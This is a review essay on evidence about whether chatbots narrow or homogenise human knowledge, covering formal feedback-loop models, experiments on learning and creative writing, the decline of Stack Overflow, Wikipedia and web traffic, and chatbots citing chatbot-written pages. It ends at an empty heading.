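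In their formal model, one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement every round and also sees the AI's current estimate, which combines everyone else's. Confident estimates count for more, but each side discounts the other's confidence by a trust factor. The AI's trust in each person is λ₁ and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂, where 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value. If N is the number of people plus the AI, the outcome depends on

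(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is 1 or less, everyone's beliefs reach the truth. If it is more than 1, the group settles on a wrong value.

For example, with 100 people and both trust factors set to 0.1, one unit of confidence from one person adds 0.1 to the AI's confidence. The AI's next estimate then adds 0.01 to each person's confidence, which returns the original unit to the group without anyone measuring anything. With trust factors of 0.11, each trip round the loop returns 1.21 units, so recycled confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from real measurements grows by the same amount every round. Early measurements are recycled most often, and eventually new ones can't change anybody's mind.

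Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, since 0.1 isn't much trust. But the result depends on the AI treating people as separate witnesses and adding up their confidence. If the AI instead gave each of 100 people a weight of 0.01, the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows. The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the group ends up, so a locked-in belief could be very close to the truth.

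They also ran a simulation in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions on four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Opinions on the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, began evenly balanced and ended at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence about people, because the 100 characters were copies of one model, the researchers had told them that the authority was an expert, and none of them received new facts.

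### A year of ChatGPT conversations

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat-1M, a dataset of 837,989 conversations. About 167,000 people chatted with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year on a website that mirrored ChatGPT. The researchers removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated. A language model then listed the concepts in the rest, and software arranged them in a hierarchy from general to specific. The main analysis covers concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' own messages, which made up about 2.5 percent of the total.

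Their measure, lineage diversity, takes two random concepts and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If the whole tree has T concepts and that branch has B, the score is

D = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

If the tree has a million concepts and every pair shares a branch of 1,000, then T/B is 1,000 and the score is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Scores range from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones.

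Over the year, the score fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers included concepts of every kind, the score fell for both groups. They suggest that some of the increases came from people discovering new uses for chatbots.

A gradual trend could have many causes, so the researchers also examined the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. The mix of users and their interests normally changes slowly, so a sudden change in the trend's slope on one of those dates would suggest that the new version caused it. They had enough data for three switches, and the slope decreased at all three. The abstract mentions "sudden but sustained drops", but the method tests for a change in slope. For two of the switches, the result held up well on other measures of diversity. For the third, GPT-3.5's update of January 2024, four of the five other measures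 showed no significant change.

The researchers then followed the most active 1 percent of users, controlling for language, date and other differences. Variety fell after version changes on all six measures, but the drop was statistically significant on only two. The drop on the main measure was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

Even if the bends are real, they don't establish a loop, which would require the new versions to have learned from what earlier users wrote. Qiu and colleagues assume this happened, without data on how OpenAI trained the models. A new version could also change what people ask for simpler reasons. Users will raise fewer political questions if it refuses more of them, and they will spend more time on code if it becomes better at programming. People may also stop mentioning religion to a chatbot without thinking about it any less. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't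 certain why the drops occurred and that other changes over time could distort their method. They propose a randomised experiment in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for some users, which would be much better evidence.

Browsing data even suggest the opposite. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people visited a wider range of websites after they began using chatbots, and often combined chatbots with ordinary search. Across all users, attention shifted from a few dominant sites towards a more diffuse set. This is also a correlation, since people may take up chatbots just when they start exploring something new, and they may not learn from the sites they visit. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that most users read the chatbot's answer and stop there.

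### Learning from a summary or from links

Experiments can better test whether chatbots cause an effect, because the researchers decide who uses one. *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search* (2025), by the marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, which asked 1,104 people to imagine that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. Some learned about the subject through Google and the others through ChatGPT, and then they all wrote their advice.

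The ChatGPT users spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice and felt that it was less their own. The Google users wrote longer, more original advice that varied more from person to person.

To test whether ChatGPT had simply given people a narrower set of facts, the researchers gave 1,979 people identical facts, either as a ChatGPT-style summary or as a set of linked web pages. In another experiment everyone used Google, but some participants got its AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results, and others got ordinary links. Summary readers still had shallower knowledge in both experiments, Melumad reports in PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*. Adding live web links to the summary didn't remove the difference. Participants in the AI Overview experiment wrote advice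 on leading a healthier lifestyle, and the people who rated it were less inclined to follow the advice from summary readers.

The Copenhagen study measured how narrow chatbots' answers are. Melumad and Yun's result suggests that people would write more alike even if a chatbot's answers contained everything a search would have found, because they would not have to choose and combine the facts themselves. If so, more varied models would only partly fix the feedback loop.

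The participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to go beyond the summary. Someone with a real garden might ask further questions. Hedrih notes that later experiments found the same pattern with topics that mattered to the participants personally, which weakens this objection. The samples were large enough to detect small differences, so a statistically significant result doesn't necessarily mean that people lose much knowledge.

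Studies in education are more favourable to chatbots. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 randomised trials of personalised chatbot learning aids, with 955 students, and found that those who had the aids scored about half a standard deviation higher on knowledge tests. The reviewers rate the certainty of this result as very low and expect the effect in a new setting to be anywhere from a considerable loss to a very large gain. *The calculator analogy* describes four large meta-analyses from 2025 that also found mostly positive effects on achievement.

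In a smaller comparison, *Communication-Based Teaching on Childhood Obesity and the Planetary Health Diet*, groups of medical students in 13 courses answered questions using one assigned source. The ChatGPT groups matched the teachers' sample answers slightly better than the Google groups (107 points against 97). The ChatGPT and Google groups produced the same amount of additional correct information, about twice as much as groups using scientific papers.

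These results are compatible. Tests in education mostly measure whether students know what the course teaches, so a tutor that helps everyone learn the same material will raise scores. Melumad and Yun studied how people respond to open questions. A class can therefore learn more on average while its students' knowledge becomes more alike.

### Ideas and writing

Experiments on creative work show the same split between individual and group. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people who worked with AI produced ideas that were 0.86 standard deviations less varied. That would be a large effect, but only six comparisons, with 1,017 participants, measured variety, and the plausible range runs from 0.40 to 1.33.

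In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tried to find out at what stage of writing the loss occurs. They asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, to write metaphors for four experiences, such as a boring class or a messy room. Some worked without AI. Others received five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. The rest had to think of their own metaphor first, and GPT-4o then suggested ways to explain it.

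The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others that the same group wrote for the same experience. Higher numbers mean less variety.

| Help from AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests only the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Ready-made metaphors reduced variety, measured as 1 minus similarity, by about 6 percent among native speakers and 9 percent among non-native speakers. When people supplied the idea themselves, variety did not fall significantly. The ideas stayed varied, but AI moved the wording of the explanations towards a common style.

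Accepting an AI's suggestion makes sense for each writer, even though it leaves the group with fewer ideas to choose from. Independent raters, who didn't know which metaphors had involved AI, scored native speakers' metaphors about 5 points higher out of 100 for novelty and surprise when AI had suggested them. Most of the benefit went to the weakest writers, and the best metaphors improved little.

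Non-native speakers could also work with the AI in their own language and have it translate the result. Those who did so produced the most varied metaphors of all the participants who used AI, but they had chosen this option themselves, so they may already have differed from the others.

Dong and Yakura also gave language models the same four tasks, providing a comparison with people that earlier studies of model output lacked. Even when they told each model to write as one of the 644 participants, with that person's age, education and background, the best model reached only 75 percent of the variety of people working without AI. People whose metaphors came from AI suggestions were still more varied than any of the models. Users evidently don't just copy what a chatbot gives them, which slows any feedback loop that runs through their writing.

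*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) reports on 247 people who each wrote two short essays, one creative and one argumentative, with five minutes for each. Some wrote alone, some had either Claude or ChatGPT as an assistant, and some had both in different roles. For example, one assistant would raise counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence.

The average similarity between the essays' main points was 0.735 for people writing alone and 0.748 for those with one assistant, a statistically significant but tiny difference. With two assistants it was 0.737, practically the same as with none. Essays improved in both AI groups by about a quarter to a third of a point on a five-point scale.

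Using two assistants may therefore be an easy way to keep ideas varied, but it is unclear whether the benefit came from the second model or from the different roles. One model told to play both roles might work as well. The difference between one assistant and two also fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065), and people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed.

The narrowing in these two experiments was modest and depended on how people used the AI. That is encouraging, but each experiment lasted well under an hour, so neither can show the effect of taking suggestions from the same chatbot every day for years. Results from a task like writing a metaphor for a messy room also may not apply to knowledge about the world.

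### Feeding people a summary of their own beliefs

Small effects could still add up if AI trains on what people believe and feeds the result back to them. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu and colleagues model such a system in a community whose members also talk to one another. Everyone starts with one piece of evidence and never gets another. After the first round of conversation, beliefs change as follows:

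new belief = (1 − β) × average belief of the people you listen to + β × AI's answer

new AI answer = ρ × old AI answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of everyone's beliefs

Here β is how much a person relies on AI, and ρ determines how slowly the AI retrains. The AI's answer hardly changes when ρ is close to 1 and follows current beliefs closely when ρ is close to 0.

In an invented example, three people want to estimate the cost of a bridge. Ana's evidence suggests 90 million, Ben's 60 million and Chloe's 30 million. If their evidence is equally reliable, the best estimate is the average, 60 million. But Ana and Ben are friends, and each gives 50 percent of the weight to their own belief, 40 percent to the other's and only 10 percent to Chloe's. Chloe gives 60 percent to her own and 20 percent to each of theirs. After one conversation, their beliefs are 72, 69 and 48 million. If they keep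 talking without AI, they will all settle on 66 million, because Ana's and Ben's evidence each ends up counting twice as much as Chloe's.

The example now adds an AI that gives all three people equal weight, and each person relies on it for half of their next belief. Its first answer is 60, the average of their original beliefs. Ana's conversations alone would take her to 0.5 × 72 + 0.4 × 69 + 0.1 × 48 = 68.4. Her new belief is 64.2, halfway between 68.4 and 60. Ben moves to about 64.1 and Chloe to 58.5.

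The AI retrains at the same time. The average belief after the first conversation was 63, already closer to what the two friends think. A slow AI (ρ = 0.9) moves from 60 to 60.3, and a fast one (ρ = 0.1) moves to 62.7. Repeating these steps until nothing changes gives the following results:

| AI in use | Final shared belief | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| Equal weights, slow retraining | 60.7 | 0.7 |
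| Equal weights, fast retraining | 62.6 | 2.6 |
| 90 percent of the weight on Ana and Ben, slow retraining | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| 90 percent of the weight on Ana and Ben, fast retraining | 68.6 | 8.6 |

An AI with balanced sources helps whether it is retrained quickly or slowly, because it brings in Chloe's evidence, which the two friends neglect. Slow retraining helps more because the AI stays close to the original evidence and absorbs less of the friends' influence on each other. An AI with lopsided sources leaves everyone worse off than having no AI, and slow retraining is then slightly more harmful because it preserves a bad starting point.

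The paper's main theorem concerns developers who don't know how divided a society is or how much each group relies on AI. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a majority and a minority whose members mostly talk among themselves, and ask which weights would improve learning at every level of reliance and at every level of division in a given range. A range of weights does this if ρ is above a certain threshold, but practically none does if ρ is below it.

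That is a demanding test, and failing it doesn't make an AI harmful. In the example, the fast AI with equal weights still reduces the error by more than half. The theorem also covers very divided societies. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, it includes societies where two members of the same group are more than 40 times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. The paper describes such extremes as convenient for the proof but not necessary. It gives no estimate of ρ for any real chatbot, so we don't know which side of the threshold today's systems fall on.

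The paper also compares one global system with several local ones. Suppose nurses know a town's hospital first-hand and farmers know its soil. One local system is trained on the nurses and answers questions about the hospital, while another is trained on the farmers and answers questions about the soil. The paper proves that these local systems improve learning on both topics compared with having none. If a single global system replaces them, learning gets worse on at least one topic. The global system has to use the same weights for every topic, so giving the nurses more weight on the hospital also gives them more weight on the soil.

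The main weakness in applying this to chatbots is the restriction to one set of weights. A model can learn to rely on medical texts for medical questions and farming texts for farming questions, and one that searches the web can find different sources for each question. A global service could then behave much like a collection of local ones. The proof also assumes that someone has already worked out which group is well informed, which people often disagree about.

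Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, study a similar loop but follow the size of errors instead of a shared belief. People pass errors on to one another, AI adds its own, and later versions of the AI train on the mixture. In the basic version of their equations, errors die out if

(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α + μ] < 1

where δ is the share of errors that people correct or forget each round, μ is the share of their information that comes from AI, and α is how strongly social networks magnify errors. If networks pass errors on without magnifying them (α = 1), the expression in square brackets equals 1, and any amount of checking is enough. If networks magnify errors by 20 percent and a tenth of people's information comes from AI, they have to correct about 15 percent each round. How fast the AI retrains affects how long errors last but not whether they eventually disappear.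 For this kind of loop, habits of checking matter more than the retraining schedule.

### When agreement is an improvement

Some of what these studies count as narrowing may be good. People once disagreed about whether the sun goes round the earth, and it was progress when most of them came to agree that it doesn't. If a chatbot persuades a thousand people to each drop a different mistaken belief about vaccines, their beliefs become less varied and more accurate. The measures of diversity in this section would record the loss of variety but not the gain in accuracy.

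Acemoglu and colleagues avoid this problem by judging a community by how far its shared belief is from the pooled evidence. In their model everyone ends up agreeing with or without AI, so agreement can't be the harm. Ana, Ben and Chloe agree on 66 without AI and on 60.7 with the best of the four AI systems, which is better by this measure. A widely used chatbot could similarly improve the beliefs of many people by giving them evidence from outside their own circle. This is a serious argument for chatbots, especially for people who would otherwise ask only their friends.

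The argument is strongest where a question has a right answer that someone can check. It explains why chatbots do well in medical education, where teachers want students to give the same correct answers. It is less persuasive for the WildChat data, because most of the moral, political and religious concepts in the main analysis concern questions without one agreed answer. It hardly applies to metaphors. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, the advice that summary readers wrote on living a healthier lifestyle may well have been correct, but other people were less inclined to follow it, so its sameness may have been a drawback even so.

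Agreement is also weaker evidence when people get their answers from the same source. Ten doctors who examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis provide ten opinions, but if they all asked the same chatbot, the patient has something closer to one. Treating those answers as ten separate opinions is the double counting in the lock-in model. It can make people too confident even when the answer is right, and they will then be slow to notice if new evidence shows that it was wrong.

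Dong and Yakura draw on research showing that groups solve problems better when their members first work out possible solutions independently and only then compare them, because early agreement cuts the search short. A chatbot may therefore improve the result if it helps people compare ten finished proposals, but consulting it before anyone has had an idea can leave the group with only three or four to compare.

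## Stack Overflow and Wikipedia after ChatGPT

When people take their questions to a private chat, public sites may lose contributions even if the chatbot's answer is right. Stack Overflow and Wikipedia keep detailed public records, so researchers can check whether people contribute less than they used to. Researchers need to count readers and writers separately, because a site can lose many visitors who would never have written anything.

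### The first months on Stack Overflow

The best-known measurement of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They counted posts (questions and answers combined) from January 2022 to May 2023, and compared Stack Overflow with four sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two of these, Mathematics and MathOverflow, cover a subject ChatGPT was then bad at. The other two, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, serve programmers in countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable.

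The comparison removes the effect of anything that changes all the sites alike. Suppose weekly posts fall from 100 to 60 on Stack Overflow and from 100 to 80 on the other sites. Stack Overflow then has 25 percent fewer posts than if it had followed the others (60/80 = 0.75), and the researchers attribute that difference to ChatGPT.

The real gap grew gradually to about 25 percent by the end of April 2023 and averaged 15 percent over the whole period. Kallel and El Louadi describe the 25 percent as a fall in questions, but it also counts answers. Questions alone fell by an average of 10 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, so answers must have fallen more.

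| Author's earlier posts | Change in posts relative to comparison sites |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1 to 10 | −22% |
| 11 to 100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

Users voted down the same share of posts as before, so ChatGPT was replacing good posts as well as bad ones. Posting fell more for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had more training text. This supports the view that ChatGPT caused much of the decline, since a general loss of interest in the site would not obviously vary with the amount of training text.

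del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25 percent a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too. It would be too high if something else had gone wrong at Stack Overflow alone during those months.

### The site in 2026

Stack Overflow users asked 1,304 new questions in July 2026, down from 207,000 in March 2014, according to Huxiu's Chinese technology report *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026). A programmer's blog post, *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, puts the July figure at 1,346. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) counted 1.81 million questions in the two years around ChatGPT's release, or about 75,000 a month. Either July figure is about 98 percent below that average.

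ChatGPT did not start the decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates its beginning to around 2014, and weekly posts had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Strict moderation drove people away. Huxiu reports that nearly half of new users' questions were closed or marked down. Around 2020, programmers also began joining groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking questions was more relaxed, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*

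But the earlier decline can't explain how few posts Stack Overflow gets now. Weekly posts were falling by about 7,000 each year, which would have left roughly 32,000 a week in 2026. The site now gets about 300 questions a week, and even with several answers to each, the total would be far below 32,000.

Chatbots may not have directly replaced every missing question, though. When fewer people ask questions, experts have less reason to visit, which makes asking less worthwhile. Because of this cycle, a moderate loss of users to chatbots could have been enough to bring down a site that was already weakening. Programmers also had good reasons to switch. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), which defends the value of answers from a crowd, cites experiments in which models' answers were competitive with Stack Overflow's and sometimes better, for example at resolving compiler errors.

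### Whether only the easy questions went

Stack Overflow says that people who report its death are confusing a change in how knowledge is accessed with its disappearance, in a reply reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). In the company's 2026 survey, 64 percent of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, and developers also reported asking more advanced ones. If chatbots had taken only the simple questions, the loss to public knowledge would be small, because the site has had answers to most of those for years.

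*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines which questions disappeared from Stack Overflow. The researchers had a language model rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python, 30 for each day from late 2020 to late 2025. Basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the sample before ChatGPT to 6.7 percent at the end, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. The code in the questions also became more complex. The fall in easy questions was concentrated in subjects the site already covered heavily, and the researchers found no comparable shift between subjects in an earlier period, 2019 to 2022.

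These are shares of a shrinking total, however. Applying the 15 percent to the earlier average of 75,000 questions a month gives about 11,000 advanced questions, and applying the 53.8 percent to July 2026 gives about 700. This is a rough calculation, since the shares are for Python and the totals are for the whole site, but it suggests that the number of advanced questions also fell by more than nine-tenths, though chatbots replaced the easy ones sooner and in greater proportion.

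Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports research by Neha Sharma, who points out that easy, routine questions also bring people to Stack Overflow. She also found that discussions became less centred on a few dominant topics after ChatGPT's release. Han and colleagues similarly found that common subjects lost share to rare ones. A diversity score like the one in the Copenhagen study might therefore have risen even as activity on the site fell.

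### Experts and newcomers

In July 2026, TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* reported that the most skilled contributors were leaving Stack Overflow "in droves". The article is based on research by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland, who followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months. The Daily Blog published his press release as *AI drives experts from online community*. After generative AI became widely available in 2022, users with high reputation scores left at an increasing rate. Less established users still tended to leave first, but their departures did not speed up in the same way, so the gap between the two groups narrowed.

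That result is milder than the headline suggests. Ching attributes the departures to "signal compression", in which AI makes expert and non-expert answers look alike, so experts no longer feel that their effort counts. The departures alone can't confirm this motive. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users in their data cut back more on answers than on questions, and they suggest a simpler motive, that an answer brings its author less attention when fewer programmers are on the site.

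Evidence from Kim and colleagues also counts against signal compression. They classified users with at least ten posts in the year before ChatGPT as consumers if 80 percent or more of those posts were questions, and as producers if 80 percent or more were answers. After ChatGPT's release, consumers asked less and answered more, and their answers became more similar to those GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions. But askers accepted a smaller share of consumers' answers than before, and a larger share of producers' answers. Askers could apparently still recognise expertise, at least in 2023 and in the experts who had stayed.

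Losing newcomers may matter more in the long run. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a preprint by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University about seven sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half, while the number of committed regulars barely changed. People usually join such a site to ask a basic question and start answering other people's questions months later. Those who take their first question to a chatbot never join, so the site will eventually run short of experts even if every current one stays.

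Researchers disagree about how much newcomers' participation has fallen. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that the decline was concentrated among newer users, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell least.

### Why Reddit did not follow

If chatbots generally stopped people from asking one another for help, other sites should have declined too. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 advice communities on Reddit, on subjects such as law, personal finance and computer trouble, with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants, where people mostly share projects and photos. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby ones between the six months starting in December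 2021 and the same months a year later, after ChatGPT's release. The increase could be chance, but the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4 percent.

They then ran the same calculation for 66 earlier pairs of periods, all before ChatGPT, so any "effect" on those dates had to come from older trends. The test showed that posts in communities such as r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask questions out of curiosity, had already been falling by about 18 percent a year for at least five years before ChatGPT's release. Their 18 percent fall relative to the hobby communities after the release is therefore not strong evidence that people turned to ChatGPT instead.

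AI-written posts might have hidden a fall in human posting, so Ibrahim and Zaki also ran an AI-text detector on 274,411 posts. By 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts had risen only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. To hide an 8 percent fall in human posts, it would have had to rise about 5 points more. A similar test of comments found no extra rise in advice communities, though the detectors recognised AI-written comments less reliably.

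Ibrahim and Zaki argue that older trends of this size could account for every published estimate, including the 25 percent for Stack Overflow. But their tests cover Reddit, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for each site's earlier trend. Stack Overflow has lost 98 percent of its questions, so its decline is hardly a statistical artifact. The Reddit study does weaken the case for treating Stack Overflow as typical. Programmers were early users of chatbots, and they can often test an answer by running the code. People who write to an advice forum about a landlord may also want to hear from someone who has had the same problem.

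### Discussion that moved out of sight

As Kallel and El Louadi point out, some of the missing discussion may have moved elsewhere, for example to company chats or closed groups. On GitHub, where programmers store and review code, *Coding Alone?* found that the link between how much individuals produced and how much they took part in public discussion had weakened. Contacts with new people and across project boundaries also fell, though less than the rest. Those programmers were evidently still working things out, but less of what they worked out was reaching the public record.

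This may be no loss to a closed group, but for everyone else it is much as if the discussion had never happened, because search engines can't find it and models trained on public text can't learn from it. AI companies do have one source that the public lacks, their chatbots' conversations with users, who describe their problems and often report whether the solution worked. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that this gives the leading companies an advantage over competitors. With this data, future models might also keep improving at programming after the public record stops growing, so the third link of Augenstein's loop could hold without the fourth.

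### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia's losses are much smaller. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported that human page views in 2025 were about 8 percent lower than a year earlier and blamed generative AI and social media, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the drop, if any, came from each.

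Google's AI summaries offer a better test, because Google introduced them in different languages at different times. *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* (McKay and Spina, 2026) describes a study in which visits to the English Wikipedia dropped soon after the summaries appeared in English, and visits to other editions dropped as the summaries reached their languages. A gradual move to social media would not explain why the drops followed the introduction of summaries in each language.

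Editing is harder to judge, because most readers never edit. Kim and colleagues cite a study which found that views and edits both declined more for articles whose content overlapped with what ChatGPT would say. Comparing articles controls for trends that affect all of Wikipedia, so the result is good evidence that chatbots have some effect on editing. It doesn't show that the effect is large, and Ibrahim and Zaki describe the effects researchers have found on contributions to Wikipedia as "bounded".

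Fewer readers could mean fewer editors later, because editors start out as readers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Wikipedia edition has 1,000 active editors, and that each year a fifth of them leave and 200 readers replace them. If readership falls by 8 percent and recruitment falls with it, only 184 readers become editors each year. The edition has 984 editors after one year and eventually settles at 920. Because the decline is gradual, stable editing today is only weak evidence that editor numbers will hold up. But recruitment may fall by less than 8 percent, since readers who only want a quick fact, such as a date of birth, were unlikely to become editors anyway.

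The same percentage decline could hurt smaller language editions of Wikipedia more, because an edition with 20 editors may have only one who knows about medicine. For now, these editions have some protection because models work less well in languages with little training text, as Han and colleagues note. On Stack Overflow, too, rarer subjects held up better than common ones. The protection will weaken as models improve in those languages. The study that McKay and Spina describe tracked visits, so it doesn't show whether editors of smaller editions are editing less.

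### What happens to visits across the web

Most websites depend on visitors for both income and contributors. Nicolas Padilla of London Business School and colleagues there and at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) studied the desktop browsing of more than a million Americans in 2022 and 2023. They counted people as adopters of ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Bard if they visited a chatbot at least once a week for three weeks in a row. UCLA Anderson Review reports that 2,041 people met this definition. The researchers compared earlier adopters with people who adopted a chatbot later.

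For about five months, the new users searched the web as much as before. Then their searches gradually fell, eventually to 21.7 percent below their earlier average. Searches with words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for the name of a website held steady. The delay suggests that people needed time to learn what a chatbot was good for. Studies covering only the first few months after ChatGPT's release could therefore easily have missed an effect.

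Total browsing barely changed, but small sites lost visits. The researchers ranked websites by traffic and divided them into four groups with equal shares of the total. The top group contained seven sites, and the bottom group about 4.5 million. Visits to the bottom group fell by 41.8 percent, while the 500 largest sites saw no significant fall. This is hard to reconcile with the browsing study by Gholami and colleagues, in which attention moved away from dominant sites after people began using chatbots. Both results could be right, because a person can visit a wider range of sites while loading fewer pages on small ones, but they suggest opposite effects of chatbots on the web's less-visited sites.

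The adopters in Padilla's study were also unusual. The long-run result comes from those who started early enough in 2023 for the researchers to follow them past the fifth month, when the tools were primitive by today's standards. Wikipedia showed no loss among these users, perhaps because they still needed a reliable place to check what a chatbot had told them.

Since then, Google has shown AI answers to people who never chose to use a chatbot. UCLA Anderson Review cites a Pew Research Center study of almost 70,000 searches by 900 American adults in March 2025.

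| What people did after a search | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the session | 26% | 16% |

Google mostly shows summaries for questions that a short text can answer. People might have clicked less on those results anyway, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. By early 2026, as many as 68 percent of American Google searches ended without a click to another public website, according to the research firm SparkToro. Google calls its total click volumes "relatively stable" and says reports of decline use flawed methods.

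Some publishers have clearly lost income. The news site Business Insider lost 55 percent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21 percent of its staff. Google launched its AI summaries in May 2024, about two years into that period, so AI can't be the only cause. UCLA Anderson Review also mentions an analysis that found even searches without a summary brought websites 41 percent fewer clicks than a year before, for unclear reasons.

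Fewer clicks don't always mean fewer contributions. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study in which Google's summaries raised the number of comments in Reddit communities by 12 percent without detectably changing the number of posts. A summary can make a visit to Reddit unnecessary, but it can also lead people to a discussion they wouldn't otherwise have found.

### Paying the sources

AI companies have begun to pay for some of this material. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024, and OpenAI formed partnerships with Reddit and Stack Overflow. The money goes to the companies that own the sites, not to the contributors, who are unpaid. It has not brought contributors back to Stack Overflow, which had about 30,000 posts a week in May 2024, around the time of the OpenAI deal, and now has about 300 questions a week.

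Stack Overflow may still do well as a business. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told ITPro that it is "far from dead" (*If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it*, 2026). The company now sells firms a system that organises and preserves internal knowledge for their own staff, and it is testing an exchange where AI agents share solutions. It is unclear whether that exchange can replace people who describe what went wrong on their own machines.

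Reddit's advice communities grew after the Google deal, and in 2024–25 their posts were 24 percent above the earlier level relative to hobby communities. Ibrahim and Zaki do not attribute this growth to the deal, because Google's AI summaries arrived in the same period and some of the posts were machine-written. If the deal helped, it may have made Reddit more prominent in search results, which would bring in people who post. A site that depends on volunteers may benefit more from those visitors than from a licence fee.

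Publishers without such deals have less bargaining power. Schemes that charge AI companies for each page they collect have not caught on, according to McKay and Spina. In June 2026, Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to link clearly to publishers in its AI answers and to let them keep their content out of its AI search features, and gave it up to nine months to comply. Cloudflare, which manages at least 30 percent of the 10,000 most popular websites, announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block AI crawlers by default on pages with advertising. Blocking may strengthen publishers' bargaining position, but Google's AI summaries are less likely to link to sites that block crawlers. Sites that spread misinformation are also far less likely to block them, so chatbots have to rely more on other sources as careful publishers withdraw.

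## Chatbots that search a web containing chatbot text

Some of the pages that remain open to chatbots are chatbot text, which creates a loop that needs no retraining. A chatbot answers a question, someone publishes the answer as an article, and a later search returns the article to a chatbot as a source. This can happen quickly. Search Engine Journal reports that one search marketer told the BBC anyone can publish a list of "the best waterproof shoes for 2026", put themselves first, and see ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews cite it within days. The audience for such answers has also grown. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), AI Overviews reached 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025.

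### One question, round by round

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, traced the loop using the question "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a live video site, and much of its video shows people playing games.) They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a set of web pages on the subject and asked it the question ten times. All ten answers differed, but every one named Kai Cenat, five named xQc, and two named Squeezie.

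The researchers then had the model expand one answer into an article, replaced one of the web pages with it, and asked the question again. An article based on one random answer has an 80 percent chance of leaving Squeezie out. If it does, the next answers have one fewer source that might mention him. After five rounds, all ten answers named exactly the same streamers. They all included xQc, but none included Ninja, whom the first answers had often mentioned. Each of nine separate runs ended with a different set of streamers, so the agreement is poor evidence of who the best streamers are.

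### Graphite's simulations

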